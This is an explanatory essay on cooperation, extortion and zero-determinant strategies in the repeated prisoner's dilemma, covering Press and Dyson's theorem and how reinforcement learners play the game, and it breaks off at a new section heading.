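# Cooperation and extortion between learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

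## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents that learn to play it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, so each can reward or punish the other for what it did in the previous round. Economists have used the repeated game to model two firms setting prices, and biologists have used it to model how cooperation could evolve among selfish organisms. More recently, computer scientists have had it played by software agents that start with no strategy and learn one from the rewards they receive. Some pairs of agents learn to defect, some learn to cooperate, and in others one agent learns to force its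 partner to accept a smaller share of the rewards.

The game dates from early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the outcome that game theory predicted. The colleagues often cooperated instead. The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

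### One round and many

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call 5, 3, 1 and 0 the conventional values for T, R, P and S. The row player's payoff comes first in the table.

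| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 (T) by defecting and 3 (R) by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 (S) by cooperating. Defection is the best reply either way, and the same holds for the column player, so two players who each choose their best reply get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The repeated game also requires that 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the conventional values, each player averages 2.5 per round by taking turns and 3 by always cooperating.

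A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff to 5 by defecting.

Repetition alone does not remove the problem. If both players know that the game lasts exactly a hundred rounds, the hundredth is an ordinary single round, so both defect in it. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It relies on the strong assumption that each player remains sure the other will reason this way, even after ninety rounds of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in practice people play long games of known length much as they play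 games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

Cooperation can be the better choice when no round is known to be the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose the other player follows "grim trigger", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating with this player yields 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

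Sustaining cooperation requires a higher δ when the opponent punishes defection more mildly. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who defects can restore its cooperation with one cooperative move and then defect again. Alternating between defection and cooperation in this way earns 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation earns at least as much only when δ is at least 2/3. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a cooperative move against someone who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change their later moves.

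Both kinds of equilibrium are instances of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players expect enough further rounds, repetition makes both mutual defection and mutual cooperation stable, so the question is which one learners reach. For any fraction of rounds, the theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction.

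### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for a long game can depend on all previous rounds, but much of the theory covers only memory-one strategies, which depend on just the last round. That round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A memory-one strategy therefore consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, plus a rule for the opening move.

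| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. It looks similar to tit-for-tat but behaves very differently once players make mistakes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection just as the first returns to cooperation, and they keep alternating, one defecting while the other cooperates, until another accident. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover in two rounds. The player who defected by accident got 5 and defects again, while the other got 0 and switches to defection. Both then receive 1 and switch back to cooperation.

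This kind of forgiveness does badly against a player who always defects. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation every second round and averages 0.5, while tit-for-tat loses only the opening round and averages 1 in the long run. Win-stay lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting.

The four-number form makes long-run payoffs easy to calculate. The two players' lists together determine the chance of passing from any outcome to any other. For instance, the chance that mutual cooperation follows mutual cooperation is the product of the two players' first numbers. From these chances one can work out how often each outcome occurs in the long run. A player's average payoff is then 3 times the share of CC, plus 5 times the share of DC, plus the share of DD. If two tit-for-tat players have the same small chance of error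 in each move, all four outcomes are equally common and each player averages 2.25, however rare the errors are. Two win-stay lose-shift players with the same rare errors average close to 3.

Press and Dyson proved that an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage over a memory-one player in the endlessly repeated game. Whatever such an opponent does, the memory-one player's score is the same as it would be against some opponent who also remembers only one round. They used this notation to find the zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs.

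Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which every submitted program played every other. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won the first, which had 14 entries, and then won a second with 63 strategies, whose designers had seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated quickly, forgave just as quickly and was easy for others to read. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so the original could well have had a different winner with different random draws. The average cooperation rate was also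 high, at 75%, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to get along with tit-for-tat. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped behind Borufsen's program, which has routines for escaping from mutual defection and from alternating defections. When they added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in sixteenth place. These results suggest that tit-for-tat is a good strategy against the opponents it happened to meet, but they don't support the much stronger claim implied by its reputation.

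### Learning from reward

Eleven of the top thirteen places in that enlarged tournament went to strategies produced by an automatic search rather than written by hand. The search tried many versions of a strategy and kept the ones that scored well. These strategies had finished training before the tournament began. In most research on learning and cooperation, however, the agents keep learning while they play each other, usually by reinforcement learning.

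In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward rather than by examples of correct moves. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. A memory-one strategy is a very small policy, and a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can represent a much larger one. The agent's return is the total reward it collects from the current step onward, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

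Future rewards usually count for less than present ones. Discounting multiplies a reward t rounds ahead by δ to the power t, where δ is a number below 1 (machine-learning papers tend to write it γ). With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which comes to 30. The letter is the same as before because an agent that discounts by 0.9 faces the same sums as a player who expects another round with probability 0.9. An agent that discounts steeply therefore has as little reason to cooperate as a player who expects the game to end soon.

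There are two main families of method. Q-learning, the older and simpler, keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each round the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best entry for the situation it is now in, and moves the old entry part of the way towards that sum:

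new entry = old entry + α × (reward + δ × best next entry − old entry)

The number α sets how far the entry moves toward the sum of the reward and δ times the best next entry. If the old entry is 20, the reward 3, the best next entry 30, δ 0.9 and α 0.1, the sum is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and the entry rises from 20 to 21. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks at random, because otherwise it would never detect that a neglected action had become a good one.

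Suppose such an agent plays against a fixed tit-for-tat player, with the last round's outcome as its situation and δ at 0.9. After mutual cooperation, the entry for cooperating settles at 30 and the entry for defecting at 29.3. An agent that defects gets 5 now, 0 in the next round, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat defects, and 3 in every round after that. So the agent learns to cooperate, though the difference is small enough for noisy estimates to hide. Against a player who always defects, the same agent's entries settle at 10 for defecting and 9 for cooperating, so it learns to defect.

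Policy-gradient methods do without the table. They adjust the policy directly, by asking which small change in its numbers would raise the expected return and then making that change. The agent usually has to estimate the answer from play: it makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely and those that preceded low returns less likely. In a game as small as this one it can also be calculated. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, described each player by five probabilities, four for the possible last rounds and one for the opening move, and moved them along the exact gradient. (Their payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1.)

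### When the other player learns too

In the examples with the table, the opponent never changed. A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward while always treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Ordinary Q-learning and policy gradients both produce naive learners. The player that Press and Dyson loosely call "evolutionary" is also a naive learner, since it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores the opponent's score and plans.

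Suppose two naive learners play each other, and both begin by cooperating with probability one half, whatever happened in the last round. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. Neither player's behaviour depends on the past, so neither sees defection punished, and both shift towards it. Once both mostly defect, cooperating earns about 0 and defecting about 1, so neither has an incentive to return to cooperation. Each change improved an agent's payoff against its partner's behaviour at that moment, but together the changes lowered their average payoff from 2.25 to 1. Other starting points and update rules can lead to different outcomes, but this example shows that two agents can each learn competently and both end up with lower payoffs.

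The agent's environment changes as its partner learns. The table entry of 30 for cooperating was correct against tit-for-tat, but it is out of date if the partner has since learned to defect. By the time the agent corrects the entry, the partner may have changed strategy again. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a fixed environment, so it does not apply.

Meulemans and colleagues name this shifting environment as one of two basic obstacles to learning in such games. The other is that the games have many equilibria, so even if both agents settle down, they may settle on a bad one. A single training program with access to both agents' information can avoid the first obstacle, but this doesn't help when separate developers build the agents. A naive learner's update also ignores the agent's influence on its partner's learning. The partner learns partly from the agent's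 moves, so what the agent does today affects what sort of partner it will have later.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on where learners end up comes from theorems, simulations, experiments and studies of real markets. A theorem covers every player that fits its assumptions, but those assumptions are often severe. Press and Dyson's players, for instance, care only about their average payoff in a game without end. Simulations can handle messier cases, but their results depend on which programs and settings the researcher includes, as tit-for-tat's performance under 1% noise illustrates. In an experiment with people or trained agents, a researcher can identify a cause by changing one condition and holding the rest fixed, but only within a game the researcher designed. Real markets have real money at stake and nobody designed them as a test, but an economist who studies one usually sees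 the prices and not the algorithms, and has to work out whether high prices came from learned cooperation between sellers or from an ordinary cause such as rising costs.

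## The Press and Dyson theorem on unilateral control of payoffs

A player who picks one of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies and never changes it forces the two players' long-run average payoffs onto a straight line that the player chose in advance. The opponent's moves determine where on the line the payoffs fall, but no strategy can move them off it. On some of these lines, the opponent's payoff is the same whatever the opponent does. On others, the opponent can gain only by letting the first player gain more.

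In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, an online discussion of their paper, Press and Dyson (2012) described how they found the result. Press had written a program to search for pairs of memory-one strategies that neither player would want to leave. It kept crashing, and the points where it crashed all lay on a plane. The program assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score, which was false at those points. Press showed this to Dyson, who emailed back the general equations a day later. The wider family of lines was new, but Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described, in a 1997 paper, strategies that fix the opponent's payoff, as Akin (2012) points out in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

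### A short proof

Call the players X and Y, and let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be X's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move written first. After each round, take the probability that X cooperates in the next round, and subtract 1 if X cooperated in this one. After CC and CD, X has just cooperated, so the result is p₁ − 1 or p₂ − 1. After DC and DD it is p₃ or p₄. The four results make a list, written p̃:

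p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = p − (1, 1, 0, 0)

Over a long game, the average of this quantity is zero. To see why, let c₁ be the probability that X cooperates in round 1, c₂ the probability for round 2, and so on. The expected value of the quantity in round 1 is c₂ − c₁, in round 2 it is c₃ − c₂, and over n rounds nearly everything cancels:

(c₂ − c₁) + (c₃ − c₂) + … + (cₙ₊₁ − cₙ) = cₙ₊₁ − c₁

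The right-hand side lies between −1 and 1 however long the game is, so dividing it by n gives an average that shrinks to zero. In everyday terms, X must switch from defection to cooperation as often as from cooperation to defection, give or take one switch. If v₁ to v₄ are the long-run shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, then

v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0

This argument makes no assumptions about Y's strategy. Later papers call the identity Akin's lemma, although Akin credits the short proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

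The second step brings in the payoffs. With the conventional values, X's payoffs for the four outcomes are S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and Y's are S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1). Write s_X and s_Y for the long-run averages, so that s_X is 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄. Now suppose X chooses the probabilities so that, for every outcome, the entry in p̃ equals α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus a constant γ:

p̃ = αS_X + βS_Y + γ

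Replacing each entry of p̃ in the identity with this expression, and remembering that the four shares add up to 1, gives

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0

This is the line, and X alone chose α, β and γ.

Press and Dyson reached the same equation by a longer route. They assumed that Y is also a memory-one player, so the two strategies determine a four-by-four table M of the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next. Multiplying the long-run shares by M leaves them unchanged, and a standard formula then expresses the average of any quantity f as a determinant, a single number computed from a square table. Three columns of the determinant's table come from M with 1 subtracted from each diagonal entry, and the fourth lists the value of f for each outcome.

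Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so we can add the first column, which holds the chances that the next outcome is CC, to the second, which holds the chances that it is CD. If X cooperates with probability p and Y with probability q, the sum is pq + p(1 − q) = p, which does not depend on Y's strategy. Once the subtracted 1s are included, the new column is p̃. If X makes p̃ equal to αS_X + βS_Y + γ, and f is that same list, two columns match, so the determinant is zero and the average of f is zero. Press and Dyson therefore named these strategies "zero-determinant".

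The short proof covers more cases, because it doesn't require Y to have a one-round memory or to play in any regular way.

### Fixing the opponent's score

An equalizer is a strategy with α = 0, so X's own payoff drops out of the equation. One example is p = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

| Last round | X cooperates next with probability | Entry of p̃ | Y's payoff | −0.2 × Y's payoff + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
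| CC | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| CD | 0.4 | −0.6 | 5 | −0.6 |
| DC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| DD | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The third and fifth columns agree, so −0.2s_Y + 0.4 = 0 and Y's average is 2.

Two opposite opponents illustrate this. If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X stays in CC with probability 0.8 and returns to it from DC with probability 0.4, so CC makes up two thirds of all rounds. Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. If Y always defects, only CD and DD occur, and CD makes up a quarter of the rounds. Y gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, which again averages 2. X's score is 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so an equalizer controls its opponent's payoff, but its own payoff depends on the opponent's strategy.

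Many other equalizers exist. With the conventional payoffs, X can pick p₁ near 1 and p₄ near 0, then set p₂ = 2p₁ − 1 − p₄ and p₃ = (1 − p₁ + 3p₄)/2. Y's score is then a weighted average of 1 and 3, with weights 1 − p₁ and p₄. X can therefore hold Y at any score from the mutual defection payoff of 1 to the mutual cooperation payoff of 3, but not outside that range.

Press and Dyson saw that X could use this to train Y. X could raise or lower the score it set for Y according to some arbitrary property of Y's last 1,000 moves. If Y adjusted its strategy to raise its score, its moves would come to have that property. X would have to change the score slowly, because Y's behaviour shows only in averages over many rounds.

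A player cannot fix their own score in this way. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the first two entries of p̃ cannot be positive and the last two cannot be negative. To fix X's own score, p̃ would have to equal αS_X + γ, whose entries are 3α + γ, γ, 5α + γ and α + γ. Since γ ≤ 0 and 5α + γ ≥ 0, α cannot be negative. Since 3α + γ ≤ 0 and α + γ ≥ 0, α cannot be positive either. So α = 0, which forces γ = 0 and gives p = (1, 1, 0, 0). This strategy repeats X's opening move forever and does not fix either player's score.

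These sign conditions are the only real obstacle to enforcing a line in the endless game. As Akin notes, multiplying a list with the right signs by a small enough positive number always produces valid probabilities without changing the line.

A test that Ueda had earlier proved for ordinary repeated games, and that appears in Nakamura and Ueda (2026), *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma game*, makes it clearer why X can fix Y's average payoff but not its own. To hold a quantity at zero on average, a player needs one action that never lets it fall below zero and another that never lets it rise above zero, whatever the opponent does. Y gets 3 or 5 when X cooperates and 0 or 1 when X defects, so X can push Y's score above or below any target between 1 and 3. X itself gets 0 or 3 when it cooperates and 1 or 5 when it defects. These ranges overlap,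 so no target separates them.

### Extortion

An extortionate strategy keeps both payoffs in the equation. It makes X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff a multiple χ of Y's surplus, so that s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1). X achieves this by setting

p̃ = φ[(S_X − 1) − χ(S_Y − 1)]

where φ is a small positive number that scales the list without altering the line. For the conventional payoffs this gives

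p = (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0)

and φ can be anything above 0 up to 1/(4χ + 1). With χ = 3 the upper limit is 1/13. Half of that, 1/26, gives p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the example that Press and Dyson used. This player usually continues mutual cooperation but defects without provocation in 2 cases out of 13, and never cooperates after mutual defection.

| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average |
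|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, CC makes up 7/11 of the rounds and DC the other 4/11. Y averages 21/11, or 1.91. X averages 41/11, or 3.73, which is more than either player would get from mutual cooperation. X's surplus is 2.73 and Y's is 0.91, which gives the required ratio of three to one. The ratio is the same in every other row with a surplus. If Y always defects, both players average 1, because X never moves away from mutual defection. If Y plays tit-for-tat, the scores must be equal, but X's surplus must also be three times Y's, so both players average 1. If both players are extortioners, each surplus must be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero.

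Y's highest possible score on this line is 1.91, which it gets by cooperating fully. A Y that cares only about its own average therefore has no reason to defect, and in Press and Dyson's numerical trials, opponents that changed their strategies in small steps towards higher scores all ended at full cooperation. If Y cooperates fully, X gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, X's score rises by less and less towards 4.33, while Y's falls towards 1, where Y has nothing to gain by cooperating.

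Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family. With χ = 1 the line is s_X = s_Y, and φ = 1/5 turns the formula into (1, 0, 1, 0). Equal scores are guaranteed because tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own, so the number of rounds in which it is the sucker differs from the number in which it is the exploiter by at most one. The scores can still be low for both players.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, describe such lines by their slope and a baseline, the payoff the strategy gets against itself. The baseline is the mutual-defection payoff for extortionate strategies and the mutual-cooperation payoff for generous ones, so a player using a generous strategy bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation.

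### Why a longer memory does not help the opponent

A longer memory gives Y no advantage if X's next move depends only on the last outcome and on chance. Suppose Y chooses each move with a rule that examines the last 1,000 rounds. In the rounds that follow mutual cooperation, X's move is unrelated to anything older that Y remembers, so how often each outcome comes next depends only on the share of those rounds in which Y cooperates. If Y cooperates in 70% of them, the long-run scores are the same as if Y had cooperated at random with probability 0.7. Making the same replacement after each of the four outcomes gives a memory-one strategy that earns both players exactly what the long-memory strategy earned them.

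The economist Drew Fudenberg offered a more intuitive explanation, which Press passed on in the online discussion with Dyson. The payoff table is the same in every round, so the past matters to a player only because the opponent reacts to it. If the opponent reacts only to the previous round, earlier rounds don't matter.

Changing strategy quickly doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson prove in an appendix that a Y who switches strategy on every move has the same effect, over many rounds, as one who plays a fixed average of those strategies. The players' payoffs therefore stay on X's line while Y learns.

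Under the theorem, memory can still be useful to Y, because Y needs experience of how X behaves to find a good reply. The equivalent memory-one strategy also depends on X. A program that first works out what kind of opponent it faces may amount to unconditional cooperation against one and constant defection against another, and no single memory-one strategy does both. This is why long-memory programs can still win tournaments. For learning agents, the most important limit is that the argument holds only if X's strategy stays fixed. If X is also learning, its next move depends on older rounds through what it has learned from them, so the theorem doesn't apply to two agents that learn from each other.

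Extra memory doesn't give the controlling player more power either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved this for games with discounting. If a strategy with any length of memory can enforce a relation between expected payoffs, a strategy that looks back only one round can enforce the same relation. This simpler strategy uses the opponent's last move and the probability with which the player was going to cooperate in that round, rather than the player's actual move.

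### The ultimatum game

Press and Dyson contrast their "evolutionary" player, a naive learner, with a player who has a theory of mind. If Y has a theory of mind, it recognises that X has a strategy of its own and could change it in response to what Y does. Sigmund and Nowak objected to the term "evolutionary" in the online discussion, arguing that single players adapt and only populations evolve.

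A naive learner no longer faces a dilemma, because it treats X's line as a fixed environment and does best on it by cooperating fully. For a player with a theory of mind, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Y can refuse an extortion factor of 3 by always defecting. This lowers Y's average payoff from 1.91 to 1 and X's from 3.73 to 1, so X loses three times as much as Y. Refusing makes sense only if it might persuade X to ask for less.

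Y's resistance can persuade X only if X is paying attention. If X has fixed the strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", resisting lowers Y's payoff without changing X's strategy. An X who is still watching might respond by lowering χ, perhaps as far as 1. The extortioner X therefore benefits from being unable to reconsider, as long as Y knows X can't and cares only about its own payoff. The theorem doesn't determine who gives way when both players can reconsider.

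Press suggested in the same discussion that if both players know about these strategies, they could make a treaty. Each would use an equalizer to hold the other's score at 3. Neither could then raise their own score by defecting, and each could lower the other's score to punish a breach.

The treaty's weakness is that a player can break it without losing anything until the other retaliates. For example, the strategy (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4) holds the opponent's average payoff at 3, so an opponent who always defects still gets 3, while the player who keeps to the treaty gets 0.5. Akin worked out which memory-one strategies avoid this problem, so that an opponent can average 3 only if both players do. With the conventional payoffs, these are the strategies with p₁ = 1 and with 1 − p₂ greater than both p₄ and two thirds of p₃. Tit-for-tat meets these conditions, but the treaty strategy and win-stay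 lose-shift just fail, because p₄ equals 1 − p₂ in both.

### How long the game must be

The basic theorem is about average scores in an endless game. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the sum from the short proof limits how far the scores can be from the line. For the equalizer (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), each entry of p̃ is −0.2 times the amount by which Y's payoff exceeds 2. The expected sum of these entries over the rounds played is between −1 and 1, so Y's expected total is within 5 points of twice the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, Y's expected average is between 1.95 and 2.05.

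Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proves a bound of this kind for every zero-determinant strategy, with any number of players. The bound holds even when the running averages never settle, as in Ueda's example of an opponent who cooperates and defects in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the one before. This matters for learning opponents, whose behaviour may never settle either. The bound is implicit in Akin's sum, but Ueda states it as a measure of how well a strategy performs. The bound also gives a practical meaning to φ, whose interpretation Press had called "not so clear". The expected drift from an extortioner's line is at most 1/φ points in total, or 26 points for the example with χ = 3 and 5 points for tit-for-tat.

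Discounting, or a constant chance that the game ends after each round, has a stronger effect because it gives the early rounds lasting weight. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found how large δ, the probability of another round, must be for each kind of control to be possible. With the conventional payoffs, equalizers exist when δ is at least 1/2, and extortionate and generous strategies exist when it is above 1/2. Grim trigger can also sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2. The smallest δ that allows an extortion factor χ is (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

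| Extortion factor χ | X's score if Y always cooperates | Y's score | Least δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.56 |

Mild extortion needs a longer game than harsh extortion. An extortioner in a discounted game must open with a defection, which puts a cooperative opponent behind at once, and a short game leaves the opponent little time to catch up to a mild ratio. At the threshold for χ = 3, δ is 9/13 and the game lasts 3.25 rounds on average. The strategy there is (1, 0, 7/9, 0) after an opening defection, which differs from tit-for-tat only in its first move and in sometimes defecting again after the opponent cooperates.

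Perfect fairness (χ = 1) requires a δ of at least 1, so it cannot be enforced in any game with a finite expected length. Dimou and McAvoy prove this for strategies of any complexity. For example, a player who always defects gains a 5-point lead over tit-for-tat in the first round and keeps it. That lead has no effect on the long-run average payoffs in an endless game, but it leaves the players with unequal payoffs when future rounds are discounted.

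Dimou and McAvoy also give a formula for the minimum δ that works for any relation between payoffs and any finite set of actions. It compares what the player can do to push the controlled quantity up with what they can do to push it down. For an equalizer with a target of 2, X's cooperation leaves Y 1 or 3 points above the target, and X's defection leaves Y 1 or 2 points below it. The gap between these ranges is 2 points. The tops of the ranges are 4 points apart and the bottoms are 3 points apart. The formula divides the gap by the larger of these distances and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 2/4, or 1/2. This agrees with Ichinose and Masuda's result. If the opponent can cause large swings within a round, X needs more future rounds to correct them. A computer can carry out the test quickly even for games with many actions.

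All of these results concern expected payoffs. In a game of three or four rounds, the actual scores can be far from the line.

### Errors, hidden rewards and more players

Y's errors don't affect X's control, because they are part of how Y plays. X's errors do, and the same algebra gives their effect. If 1% of X's moves come out wrong, X's actual probabilities of cooperating differ slightly from the intended ones. An equalizer whose probabilities are well away from 0 and 1 can correct for this by setting them slightly higher or lower. An extortioner cannot, because extortion requires X never to cooperate after mutual defection, and errors will sometimes make X do so. With 1% errors, the extortioner from the example averages 0.98 against a player who always defects, while the defector averages 1.08. Misreading the opponent's last move has a similar effect, since X will sometimes respond to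 a defection as if it had been cooperation.

Control also depends on X knowing what the outcomes are worth to Y. In the proof, X's strategy fixes a relation between the frequencies of the four outcomes, and X needs the payoff table to turn this into a relation between payoffs. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, studied players whose payoff falls whenever their move goes against a disposition that the other player cannot see. X then cannot control payoffs exactly, but under some conditions can still enforce an inequality, such as a ceiling on Y's payoff.

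The payoff table may also change over time. Nakamura and Ueda examined a game that alternates between two tables which form a prisoner's dilemma only on average. Tit-for-tat does not always equalize the scores in this game, and for some payoffs no zero-determinant strategy equalizes them.

The theory also covers games with more than two moves. McAvoy and Hauert's *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) extends the result on unilateral control to discounted games with any set of actions, including continuous ones. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) applies the idea to competing firms that choose how much to produce.

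Adding players weakens control in a different way. The identity in the short proof concerns only X's own moves, so it holds with any number of opponents, but it still yields only one equation. Nakamura and Ueda note that a fair strategy in a group game makes X's payoff equal to the average of the other players' payoffs. One opponent can still do well at another's expense. The condition for control is also harder to meet if X's action has only a small influence on everyone's payoff, because X must be able to push the controlled quantity in either direction even when all the others push the opposite way.

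### The option to leave

In all of these games, the opponent has to keep playing. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, asked what X can still enforce if Y can end the relationship after seeing the outcome of any round. Each player's payoff is the total earned before the exit, and leaving adds nothing to it.

The proof compares a Y that leaves now with a Y that plays exactly one more round and then leaves. If X's relation between the total payoffs holds for both, the extra round must contribute zero to it on average, whatever move Y makes. The same applies after every history that can occur, so X must balance each round separately. Zero-determinant strategies normally let a round deviate from the relation and correct for it later, but an opponent who can leave may not stay for the correction.

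With the conventional payoffs, X can no longer enforce any relation between the two players' totals alone. X can enforce only relations that also include the expected number of rounds, and only by cooperating with the same probability in every round, whatever Y does. If X always defects, for example, X's total plus four times Y's total equals five times the number of rounds. Enforcing such a relation gives X little influence, because a player who never reacts to Y cannot reward or punish Y's moves.

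Kangas's theorem rules out exact control, which is a demanding standard, but the sum from the short proof still limits how much Y can gain by choosing when to leave. Against the equalizer that holds Y at 2, an opponent who leaves at the best moment can expect a total at most 5 points higher than 2 per round would give, however long the relationship lasted. This gain hardly matters over 1,000 rounds, but it can be most of the payoff in a short relationship, as when a player defects once against tit-for-tat and leaves with 5 points to the other's 0. An opponent who can then start again with a new partner can collect those points every time.

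## What mathematics says about simple learners

Press and Dyson's theorem describes what a player can enforce with a fixed strategy. It doesn't predict which strategies two learners will reach, or how a learner will respond to a player trying to control the learner's payoff. We can calculate much of this for gradient learners and Q-learners.

### Two learners without memory

Suppose X cooperates with probability x and Y with probability y in every round, whatever happened before. With the conventional payoffs, X's expected payoff per round is

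3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy

The gradient, the rate at which this payoff changes as x rises, is −(1 + y). This is negative for every value of y, so X always gains by cooperating less, and it gains most when Y cooperates most. The same is true for Y. If each player changes its probability of cooperating at a rate equal to its gradient, two players who start at 1/2 both reach zero after 0.41 units of time. Even if they start close to certain cooperation, they reach zero after 0.69 units.

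By the same calculation, Y's payoff rises at a rate of 4 − y as x rises, so each step X takes towards defection lowers Y's payoff by more than it raises X's. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two payoffs would have a gradient of 3 − 2y, which is always positive, so the same learning method would take it to full cooperation. The agents here defect because each is rewarded only for its own payoff, and a better optimiser would only reach defection faster.

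Q-learners without memory do little better. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) summarises an analysis by Banchio and Mantegazza, who replaced the randomness of Q-learning with averages. In the averaged version, the agents can always settle into defection, and they can never settle with a higher table entry for cooperating than for defecting. For some payoffs and exploration rates, they can also settle with the two entries equal and cooperate part of the time. Neither agent can punish a defection it doesn't remember, so this partial cooperation involves no deterrence. Bertrand and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the missing memory.

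### What one round of memory changes

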